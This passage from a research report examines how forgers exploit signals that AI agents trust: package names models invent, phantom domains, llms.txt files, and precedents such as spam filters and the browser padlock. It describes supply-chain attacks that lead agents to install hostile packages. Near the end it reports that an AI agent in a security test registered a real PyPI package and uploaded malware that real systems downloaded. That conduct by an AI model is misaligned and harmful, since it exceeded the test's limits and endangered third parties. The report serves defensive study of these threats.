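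If forgery is equally hard for all forgers, they will all start once trust in the signal is high enough to make it worthwhile, and the signal's reliability will drop suddenly. Suppose reliability is 0.9 when the weight is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. Retraining then alternates the weight between 0.9 and 0.2, and no stable weight exists. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show why they need the sensitivity condition. In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, had already shown that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without such jumps.

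A group's combined response can change smoothly even when each individual's behavior jumps. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) considers people who may be poorly informed or not strategic at all, and finds that stable models exist if their combined response changes smoothly. Forgers differ in their costs, skills and knowledge, so their combined response plausibly changes smoothly for a signal that many sellers can copy, such as a shop badge. A smooth change is less likely for a single package name, because one registration is enough to turn an unclaimed name into a hostile package, though the total number of such registrations may still grow gradually.

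The basic theory assumes a single developer, but many companies release agents that read the same signals. Suppose that two developers' agents affect the earlier signal equally, so that its reliability is 0.9 − 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂). Either developer alone would settle on a weight of 0.6. If both start at 0.9 and retrain at the same time, they drive the reliability to zero, abandon the signal, and return to it when it recovers. Each developer's influence alone is below the threshold, but their combined influence reaches it. If they take turns retraining instead, both weights settle at 0.45. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that when several decision makers predict the same outcome, the result can range from stability to mathematical chaos, depending partly on how cautiously they update. Khan and colleagues' finding that larger models rank sources similarly suggests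 that developers' influence on some signals could add up in this way.

The theorem assumes that people have fully responded to one model before the developer trains the next. Developers of language models don't wait for this, and forgers may take months to notice an opportunity. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the data depend on their own recent past as well as on the current model, including one in which only part of the population responds at each step. A slow response can steady the loop. If the signal with ε = 1.2 moves only halfway to its new level before each retraining, its weight goes from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.405 and settles near 0.41 instead of cycling. Developers can also choose how much data to gather before each release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that releasing a model after every update works well when people respond weakly, but that collecting more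 data before each release reaches stability faster when they respond strongly.

**Other causes of change.** Signals also change for reasons unrelated to agents, such as new tactics against human readers. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from sources the model does not affect. The condition for successful retraining loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so if half the data come from outside, retraining can still succeed when the model's influence on the rest is twice as strong. But the stable model changes whenever the outside data change, and retraining follows it closely only if it changes slowly.

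The theory also assumes that a developer can see how reliable a signal has become. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank may wait years to learn whether an applicant defaults. An agent may never detect that a package it installed was hostile. New data then record agents' choices but not whether they were good, and a developer who treats every completed task as a success could strengthen the agent's trust in a forged signal. Some systems also learn from data they helped create. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the idea of a stable model to such language models and treats estimating the sensitivity of the data as a key step.

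Hardt shows that in a simple enough setting, this sensitivity is easy to calculate from three successive versions of a model. In the first example, the weight fell by 0.45 and then rose by 0.225. The second change divided by the first is −0.5, which equals −ε. This calculation fails if the signal is also changing for other reasons. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of models and observing the results. Most experiments instead add a simulated response to an existing dataset. It is therefore unknown what ε is for a package name or a consent banner, or whether retraining on such signals would settle or cycle.

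## What happened when earlier machines and people relied on cheap signals?

People were exploiting easily faked signals long before AI agents existed. Spammers disguised messages to get past email filters, and website owners arranged links to rank higher in search results. Phishers, who build fake websites to steal passwords and card numbers, got their sites to display the browser padlock. In Kenya, three economists paid people to mislead an algorithm in order to measure the response.

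### Email filters

Early spam filters judged a message by its words. The usual method, naive Bayes, scores each word by the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. If "free" is ten times as common in spam, it scores 2.3, and if "syntax" is 20 times as common in legitimate mail, it scores −3. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

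A spammer can very easily offset a suspicious word such as "free" by adding an innocent one such as "syntax". *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that filters that judged messages by their words worked well at first, but spammers soon learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When developers updated the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones. The main limit on spammers was that the message still had to sell something.

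To see how much damage this could do, the researchers simulated a spammer using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each added word, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. When the spammer added words, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter missed 408.

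The simulated spammer knew every score in the filter, so this is close to a worst case. But another test suggests that deliberate tampering, not just unfamiliar mail, did the damage. The researchers trained filters on the linguistics list and tried them on a different collection, which included conference and job announcements. The filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection.

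Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for tampering. For each innocent-looking message, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This works because every change has a downside for the spammer, who therefore stops as soon as the message passes, so messages that only just pass are suspicious. The new filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, about as many as the ordinary filter missed without tampering, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 164 when the spammer used synonyms. However, it had exact information about how large the downside of each change was for the spammer, which few real filters have.

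The contest did not settle when both sides kept adapting. In the version where the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words typical of legitimate mail became common in spam, so the next filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again. The last section described a signal that swung between full trust and none in the same way. But the filter's performance never collapsed, and the filter designed to account for tampering beat the ordinary one in every round.

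Outside the simulation, filters continued to work because people kept rebuilding them. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to automate much of that work but thought it would always need some human help.

### Search ranking

Search engines have long treated a link to a page as a vote for it, assuming that people link to pages they find useful. In the original formula of PageRank, Google's method for ranking pages, each page's score is 0.15 plus 85% of what it receives from other pages, and each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. A link from a popular page is therefore worth much more than one from a page that nobody links to.

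This weighting makes a single forged vote nearly worthless, but it doesn't stop anyone from forging many. A shop owner can set up a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to link to other pages. If 1,000 such pages have a score of 0.15 each and link only to the shop, the shop's score rises by 0.85 × 0.15 × 1,000, or 127.5. The shop would gain as much from being the only link on a page with a score of 150, which is 150 times the average. The cost of forging votes depends on the cost of setting up pages, which software can make very low.

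By 2004, Dalvi and colleagues were describing another continuing contest, in which website owners manipulated pages and links to inflate their rankings and search engines changed their formulas to bring the rankings back down. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an industry estimate that companies spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher. The estimate covers all such adjustments, not only links, and it doesn't measure how much worse the search results became. It does suggest that rankings still respond to manipulation, since companies would otherwise have little reason to pay for it. It also fits Hennessy and Goodhart's argument that a signal can stay useful while everyone, including honest senders, has to spend money to keep up.

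### The browser padlock

Since the 1990s, web browsers have shown a padlock on sites that use HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between browser and site. The padlock means that outsiders cannot read or alter that traffic, not that the site's owner is honest.

Many people still read the padlock as a sign that a site is trustworthy. When Google's researchers showed people a made-up online shop, the participants looked at the padlock to judge whether they could trust the shop. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), a Chromium Blog post by Chrome's security team, reports that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study knew what the padlock meant. The mistake was understandable, because when HTTPS was rare, shops and sites with password-protected accounts had particular reason to use it.

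To display a padlock, a site needs a certificate, a digital file that lets the browser set up an encrypted connection. Let's Encrypt issues certificates automatically and for free. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) is an industry association that collects reports of phishing attacks. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018) describes a phisher who bought a domain in January 2018, got a free certificate for it, and immediately used it for a fake PayPal page.

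One of its members, the security firm PhishLabs, tracked how many phishing sites used HTTPS. The later figures appeared in news articles including Engadget's *Half of phishing sites trick you into thinking they're 'secure'* (2018), The SSL Store's *58% of Phishing Websites Now Use HTTPS* and Anderson's *74% of Phishing Sites Now Use HTTPS*.

| Period | Phishing sites using HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
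| Third quarter of 2016 | Under 3% | APWG |
| Third quarter of 2017 | Almost 25% | APWG |
| Second quarter of 2018 | 35% | Engadget |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% | Engadget |
| First quarter of 2019 | 58% | The SSL Store |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 74% | Anderson |
| 2023 | Nearly all | Chromium Blog |

The only sign of a pause was in late 2018, when APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2018* recorded the first fall in the number of phishing attacks hosted on HTTPS sites. But the total number of phishing sites was falling too, and the share using HTTPS was higher again by early 2019.

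Some of the growth in HTTPS phishing came from the spread of HTTPS across the web. Some phishing pages sit on honest websites that criminals have broken into, so they display the padlock if the real owner had obtained a certificate. But when PhishLabs examined HTTPS phishing sites imitating two heavily targeted brands in 2017, nearly three quarters were on domains that the phishers had registered themselves, so the phishers had probably arranged the certificates too.

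Phishers may not always have obtained HTTPS certificates to look trustworthy. In 2018, Chrome was preparing to label every page without HTTPS "not secure", which gave phishers and honest site owners the same reason to get a certificate. PhishLabs linked that year's jump in phishing sites using HTTPS partly to phishers responding to software changes of this kind.

A padlock is evidence that a site is honest only if padlocks are more common on honest sites than on fake ones. When almost 25% of phishing sites had one, Chrome's desktop users were loading more than half of their pages over HTTPS, so the padlock was roughly twice as common in ordinary browsing as on phishing sites. By 2023, over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows and nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, a ratio of about one. These ratios are rough because they compare page loads with sites, but by then a padlock was almost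 no evidence of honesty.

Google first tried to correct the misunderstanding by redesigning the padlock icon in 2016, but few people understood it five years later. Chromium Blog's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018) announced that Chrome would drop the word "Secure" from the address bar and instead warn about pages without HTTPS, so that people could treat an unmarked page as normal. In 2023, Google replaced the padlock with a settings icon, partly because the new icon does not imply that a site is trustworthy. In an earlier trial of a neutral icon, people had opened the site's settings more often and shown no confusion.

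The padlock always correctly indicated that a connection was encrypted. Encrypted connections became nearly universal, and Chrome still shows a padlock inside the menu that describes the connection. But people also inferred from the padlock that the site itself was trustworthy, and that inference failed.

### Paying people to mislead an algorithm

Of the four cases, the Kenya experiment comes closest to directly measuring how data change when a decision rule changes. The signal was how people used their phones, and an algorithm read it. Lenders in Kenya already used such data to decide who should get small loans through phone apps, and 27% of adults had one of these loans outstanding. Borrowers therefore had an obvious reason to manipulate the data. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report of a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000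 in a day.

The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 volunteers used their phones and paid them each week. In some weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use, which showed how people behaved without incentives. In others, the app paid people for a single behaviour, for example giving them 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard it was for people to change each behaviour.

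They assumed the same cost formula as Hennessy and Goodhart, so someone who earns b cents per unit of a behaviour does best by changing it by b/c units, where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. For sending texts, c was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For making calls, c was about 0.48, so the same payment should produce only two extra calls. People found it harder to change behaviour that depended on others, such as how many calls they received, and hardest to change complicated patterns, such as how much their texting varied from day to day. People also differed widely in skill, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

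The estimates for single behaviours are often imprecise, but for the rewarded behaviours taken together, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the payments had no effect.

In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them, based on their phone use, as having a certain trait, such as a high income. Some people saw the exact rule and a pay calculator, while others were told only which trait would be rewarded. People responded within a week, but those who did not know the rule often changed the wrong things. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. People trying to pass as high earners without seeing the rule did the opposite on average, although the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all the traits, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction 75% of the time when people saw the rule and 39% of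 the time when they did not.

The researchers compared a standard rule with a "strategy-robust" one. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted each trait when nobody was gaming them. For the robust rule, the researchers used their estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change to predict how people would respond to the rule, then chose the weights that would work best after that response. They were aiming for the performatively optimal model described in the last section, instead of waiting for retraining to reach a stable one. For income, the robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters, dropped texts received, and kept most of the weight on calls made.

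| Rule | Average error when people did not know the rule | Average error when people knew the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The error is the typical gap between what the rule paid a person and what their actual traits warranted, across all the traits tested. The standard rule's error was 23% larger when the rule was revealed than when it was secret. The revealed robust rule's error was only 9% larger than the secret standard rule's. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported 17% and 6%, so the exact figures depend on choices in the analysis. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant.

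On data from weeks without incentives, the robust rule's error was about 2% higher than the standard rule's. The robust rule also depended on knowing how hard manipulation was. When the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulation, rules built on those predictions still did much better than the standard rule for one of two traits and about the same for the other.

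Simpler remedies did less well in simulation. Removing every easily changed behaviour also removed useful information, and sometimes left the rule with no behaviours to use. Repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than not retraining at all.

In the real experiment, the standard rule's error once people knew the rule was $4.64, far below the $7.78 that the researchers' model had predicted. One possible reason is that each challenge lasted only a week, which left little time to practise. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the first public version of the study's results, reports that the team tried to allow for this by using focus groups to find the most effective tricks and by discussing ways of changing each behaviour with participants when they joined. The result also calls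 for caution because phone use was a weak signal from the start, explaining only about 3% of the differences in income, so there was little accuracy to lose.

### Why some signals held up better than others

The padlock lost nearly all its value as evidence of honesty, while the other signals lost only part of theirs. Spence's condition helps explain the difference, because a free certificate costs a phisher no more than it costs a bank. Forgers of the other signals faced limits, since spam has to contain a sales pitch and the phone users in Kenya had to spend time and airtime. Cost alone does not explain the difference, though, because padding an email with innocent words is also free.

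Spam filters remained useful because their developers could adjust them. Most people recognise spam when they see it, so developers can easily find out when a filter fails. Even a word that spammers have made useless as a signal can become useful again after they stop using it. People who trusted the padlock had no such feedback. They could not tell from a stolen password that the padlock had misled them, and a new design did not correct their belief. Google could solve the problem only by removing the padlock.

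An agent could resemble either the earlier machines or the people. A developer who learns of a forged package can retrain the agent or block the package for all the agent's users at once, which is much easier than re-educating the public. But if no one notices the forgery, the agent will keep trusting the signal, as people kept trusting the browser padlock.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

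Forgers may gain more by fooling agents than they did by fooling these earlier readers. A spammer who gets past a filter earns nothing until a person reads the message and buys something, and a phisher earns nothing until a person types a password. An agent that installs a hostile package completes the attack itself. Forgers can also test a public model repeatedly, whereas the Kenyan volunteers who saw only the name of the trait had little chance to experiment.

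Other differences suggest that forgers will respond to agents more slowly than people in Kenya responded to the app. The app told people what they could earn and paid them within days, whereas people who forge signals for agents can't be sure of a reward and may be prosecuted. The Kenyan results therefore can't give us a figure for how quickly forgers will respond.

The padlock is also a weaker precedent than its steep rise suggests. Its readers were people throughout, and the change came when certificates became free and browsers began to penalise sites without them. The case shows that a signal like this can lose its meaning within a few years and that people may go on trusting it, but it does not show that a new kind of reader can cause this.

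Spam filters provide better evidence for that. Adding the word "syntax" to an advertisement wouldn't impress the person reading it, so spammers must have added it because of the filter. With most forged signals on today's web, it is harder to tell whether agents were the target, because a misleading badge or a lookalike shop name can also fool people.

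## Do attackers claim the package names and web addresses that models invent?

Package names and web addresses are better than badges or shop names for testing whether forgers respond to machines, because models invent some names that a person would rarely think of. Security researchers have found malware and phishing sites behind names that models produce. It is much harder to show that someone registered a name because models produce it, and there is no such evidence for the attacks that security firms and reporters had linked to invented names by late 2026.

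### How often models invent package names

A language model writes a package name a few letters at a time. Cybersecurity researcher Joseph Spracklen explains in the Communications of the ACM article *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that a model can start a name with letters that no real package name starts with. It then finishes the name with something plausible.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. The researchers took prompts from popular programming questions on Stack Overflow and from descriptions of widely used packages, then used sixteen models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and when the researchers retested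 some of them, 43% came back in all ten runs.

That repetition matters more to a forger than the overall rate, because a name that a model invents only once is worthless to register.

In April 2026, Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same prompts to five newer models. The fourth version of his paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the first three. In those versions, he had checked names against an outdated list of packages. He had also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. For the fourth version, he looked up each doubtful name in the live registries on two days, using two methods each time. He counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model produced it.

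Across 199,840 responses, the five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, about the same as the 3.59% of the best model in 2024. Most of the improvement since then was among the models with the highest rates. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, invented 4.80%, far below the 2024 average for open models.

These rates may not match what agents do now. Newer models are more capable than all five, and unlike an agent, none could look up a name before writing it. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of its prompts.

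Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One model with about 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. These rates also depend on careful counting, since mistaking Python's built-in modules for missing packages would have raised the eight-model average to 32.3%.

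### A few names account for much of the problem

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models tend to make one-off mistakes instead of all inventing the same name, which would leave forgers little to gain. Churilov's data show a more mixed pattern. The five models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names but 42% of the times that a model invented a name.

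The 104 names appeared 26 times each on average, or about once in 7,700 responses. If agents produced a million similar responses a day, an average name would appear about 130 times. Many of those mentions might not lead to an installation, but Churilov's entire study cost only about $1,160 in model fees, so a forger would not need many victims.

Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from the name of a registered package, so anyone who registers one of these could just as well be typosquatting as exploiting a model's invention.

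### How often people register the invented names

An accidental leak allowed Churilov to study what happened to the names afterwards. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all the models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security firm that monitors package registries. The next day, the list ended up in a public code repository, and from there in an open archive. It stayed available until 7 November, and a stranger's copy is still online. The first two versions of the paper also included a few of the names.

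This created a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody planned. If publishing invented names attracts forgers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the comparison method before checking which names people had registered. The published group contained all 104 shared names. The main comparison group contained the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented, none of which was on the list. The main test compared names of similar length and frequency, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

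| Names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|
| All published names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) |
| All unpublished names | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |
| Published names in the main test | 0 of 87 (0%) |
| Unpublished names in the main test | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |

In all, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%. Publishing a name had no detectable effect on whether someone registered it. In the main test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to 2.5 points higher.

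However, the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Publication would have had to raise the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%, or roughly nine of the 87 names, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would probably have missed a doubling of the rate. The archive had only 20 downloads, so few people may have seen the list. PyPI also refuses some names, and its security team told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the 100 or more PyPI names on the original list. Churilov did not establish how many names in each group were open to registration, so blocked names could have hidden an effect.

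Even a much larger experiment of this kind would have tested only whether a published list attracts forgers, who don't need a list if they can query the models directly.

Churilov draws no conclusion about why people registered the 25 names. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and the one registered name from the published list also led to an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some of them may be harmless, since researchers and registry staff sometimes register names to stop attackers from using them. Even the low rate matters for methods that train models to stop inventing names if those methods treat every registered name as genuine.

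The five models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had put its own placeholders on 13 of the names. Because the malware predates the suggestions Churilov recorded, these cases are not clear evidence of slopsquatting. The models may have learned the names from text that mentioned the packages. The attackers may also have picked names that sound right to people and that models tend to generate too, or an older model may have invented the names first.

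### Invented web addresses

A phantom domain is a web domain that a model invents for a real organisation and that someone else has registered or could register. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave two models 685,339 prompts about the online services of 913 brands for *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026). The models returned 2.1 million different URLs (full web addresses). Security databases flagged 0.61% of them as malicious, and about 37% led nowhere.

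Attackers could not have claimed most of the URLs that led nowhere. About half were missing pages on real websites, and 39.5% were missing subdomains, which only the owner of the main domain can create. In the remaining 10.8%, or about 87,630 URLs, the main domain itself was unregistered, so anyone could have bought it. Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with that figure because each URL has only one main domain.

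The researchers monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. They report that attackers registered domains 18 to 51 days after the models produced them, although the shortest gap in the cases they describe is 23 days.

| Organisation imitated | Time from the researchers' first record of the domain to its registration |
|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days |
| A regional European bank | 35 days |
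| A sports betting company | 40 days |
| A competing betting company | 45 days |
| A national postal service | 51 days |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier |

These delays are weak evidence about cause. They are counted from the day the researchers first obtained a domain from a model, but the models had been available since April and June 2025 and might have produced the same domain at any time since. A delay of 23 days therefore depends on when Unit 42 queried the model. The attacker may have had the name long before then, or may never have seen it in a model's output.

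Chance could explain some of the matches. Phishers have long combined a brand with a word such as "login" or "business", and three of the six domains follow that pattern. A list of 250,000 plausible domains would probably include some that phishers were going to choose anyway. Unit 42 does not report how many domains on the list were registered in total, or how many equally plausible domains outside the list were. One person registered both betting domains within 18 minutes, so the five later registrations are not five independent pieces of evidence.

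The Emirati bank's domain is one such coincidence. An attacker registered it on 1 April 2025 to steal the login details of companies' database administrators. One of the two models came out in June, and Unit 42's system produced the domain 11 months after the registration. Unit 42 writes that people and models "independently converged" on the name. The case also contradicts Unit 42's general statement that both models were released before anyone registered the malicious domains in the study.

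Unit 42 relies most on the case of the postal marketplace, in which the attacker used an AI coding assistant to build the fake site. It concludes that the attacker and Unit 42's own system both arrived at the domain through a model's prediction. But the records it describes show only that the assistant copied shop pages and wrote code for the site, not that a model chose the domain.

Unit 42 also does not show that a model sent anyone to these sites. The fake marketplace asked for card details and identity documents, and the fake postal site offered a phone app, so both were built to deceive people. Phishers could have brought in visitors by email or text message, as they did before agents existed.

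The figures probably also overstate how often ordinary users would see invented addresses, because both models were small, low-cost versions from 2025 and the researchers wrote prompts to exploit known weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells protection against malicious domains and promotes it in the same article. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless treats the causal claim as settled and classifies the attacks as harm to which AI directly contributed.

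### How invented names spread through documents

An invented name can also reach agents that would never have invented it themselves. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026), a researcher at the security firm Aikido, describes searching public code for install commands that named missing packages. The invented name react-codeshift appeared in more than 200 repositories. It looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

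Eriksen traced the name to a change made to one repository in October 2025. The change added 47 model-written "skills" (instruction files for agents), at least two of which contained the invented name. Other people copied the repository, and one translated the file into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, 237 repositories contained it.

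The new package was empty, but it was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads mostly to automated copying and security scans, which normally stop after that, and thinks the later ones came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts do not show who downloaded the package, and a few people or late scans could produce numbers this small.

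No attacker was involved in this case, and a forger could have found the name without using a model, by searching public files for missing packages as Eriksen did. The case also shows how agents' training data can change without any forgery. If a later model is trained on those 237 repositories, its training data will contain the invented name many times, in files that look like working instructions.

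An earlier test shows why download counts are hard to interpret. Bar Lanyado, then at the security firm Lasso, noticed that models often recommended a nonexistent Python package, huggingface-cli, and published a harmless package under that name. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* (2024) reports more than 15,000 and notes that they could have come from generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes. The real tool has a very similar install command, so people could easily have made the same error themselves. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, adds that the technology company Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

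Wrong names also appear in llms.txt files, which many websites now publish to describe their contents to language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500. The researchers found 8,265 of these files, and on 120 sites, about 2% of those studied, the files pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. A Japanese report on the same research, 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, instead gives the number of files as 8,565, and counts more than 237 references to unregistered packages or domains.

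The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages under them that reported back when installed. According to TechRadar, the first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. 三村 says the first arrived in under four minutes. The agents that installed the packages included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

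This is stronger evidence than Eriksen's that agents will install whatever package someone registers under an unclaimed name, but weaker evidence about invented names, because models may not have invented these. Some could be typing or copying errors, or the names of packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned. An agent also has more reason to trust a name in a company's documentation than one that only sounds plausible, and a careful person might well have installed the same package.

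Most mistakes in llms.txt files probably go unread. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (2026) found that 97% of the files in its sample received no visits in May 2026, and that only about a fifth of the visits to the rest came from named AI tools. But an attacker needs only a few files that agents read. 三村 also reports a malicious npm package in a case related to Clerk, a provider of login software.

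### Attacks that reporters linked to invented names

In August 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within days. Loupia (2026) stated in the headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, that nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations. Paul McCarty of the project OpenSourceMalware, whose findings started the coverage, was more cautious. He told The Hacker News that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated.

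The security firm Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 packages and found that the attacker had automated much of the work, creating many accounts and publishing a few packages from each. Many of the names combined recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words, which a program could do without a language model. Sonatype does not mention invented names, and McCarty does not report that any model suggests the names used in this campaign.

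Other details suggest a different kind of attack. "BNPL" is a common abbreviation for "buy now, pay later", and The Hacker News reports that the malware contained the web domains of Russian financial companies. It also reports a suspected link to an April campaign that used dependency confusion, in which an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one, hoping the company's computers will fetch the wrong package. Names built from a payment firm's internal jargon would suit this kind of attack better than one that relies on names invented by a general coding model. This explanation is also unproven, but it fits the reported details at least as well.

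Evidence from a single package can be just as ambiguous. Durnas describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, whose name shortens that of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suspects slopsquatting but acknowledges that Aikido "can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". A person, not just a model, could easily shorten the name this way.

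Attackers seem to be taking an interest in coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's warning that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems". The security firm ReversingLabs describes packages from a hacking group called Famous Chollima that have fooled coding agents more often than people. In one case, an agent added such a package to a cryptocurrency trading program, which exposed users' funds. Those packages did not rely on names that models had invented. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes a demonstration in which researchers showed that an attack through invented names can work against popular AI assistants.

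### What would show that models were the cause?

When a model and a forger produce the same name, the forger may have copied the model, the model may have learned the name from the forger's package, or both may have followed the same naming habits. Installing the package does the same harm in each case, but the explanation affects how the threat is likely to grow. If forgers copy models, they should register more invented names as more people use agents. If the match is a coincidence, wider use of agents should have little effect on how many such names forgers register, although each hostile package could harm more people.

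Release dates make it fairly easy to rule out that a model learned a name from a package, since it cannot have learned about a package that did not exist yet. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a name as invented if the package first appeared after the model's training data ended, even if the package exists now. This rule does not show why someone later registered the name, so it takes other evidence to tell whether they copied it from a model's output or chose it independently.

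| Evidence | If forgers follow models | If forgers and models share naming habits |
|---|---|---|
| Registration rates for invented names and for equally plausible names that no model invents | Higher for invented names | About the same |
| Registrations after a new model starts inventing a name | They rise | They do not change |
| Registrations after models stop inventing a name | They fall | They do not change |
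| Names that one forger registers together | They have little in common except that a model invents them | They follow an obvious pattern, such as a brand plus "login" |

The most useful comparison would be with equally plausible names that no model invents, but neither Churilov nor Unit 42 made it. Churilov found that people registered about 1% of invented names within six months. If people also registered 1% of the comparison names, models would explain none of the registrations. If they registered only 0.2%, models would explain about four fifths. A study would need about 4,700 names in each group, roughly twice Churilov's total, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

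Researchers could also check whether forgers prefer the names that models invent most often. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models had invented were registered no more often than the rest. This is slight evidence against the idea that forgers were choosing names from models' output, but only one of the 104 was registered, and PyPI may have blocked many of the others. Even a clear preference would not have settled the matter, because a name that five models invent may also occur readily to people.

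Investigators might find direct evidence of a forger's reasons, such as records of the forger asking models for package names and then registering the ones that didn't exist. They would not need statistics to interpret such records. Malware that runs only when an agent installs it would show that the forger hoped to reach agents, though not where the name came from.

In one case, the reason for registering a name is fairly clear, because an AI agent did it during a security test. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how Claude read a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded malware, expecting the test environment to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded the package in about an hour. This was not slopsquatting, because Claude found the name in a document, but it shows that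 an agent can forge a signal as well as be deceived by one.

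## How do agents respond to familiar banners, buttons and badges that mislead?

Misleading banners and badges already worked on people before agents came along, unlike invented package names. If agents respond to them as people do, a website owner can profit from agents without changing the site. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether they do by sending agents to pages with misleading features and recording how the agents behave.

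### Cookie banners

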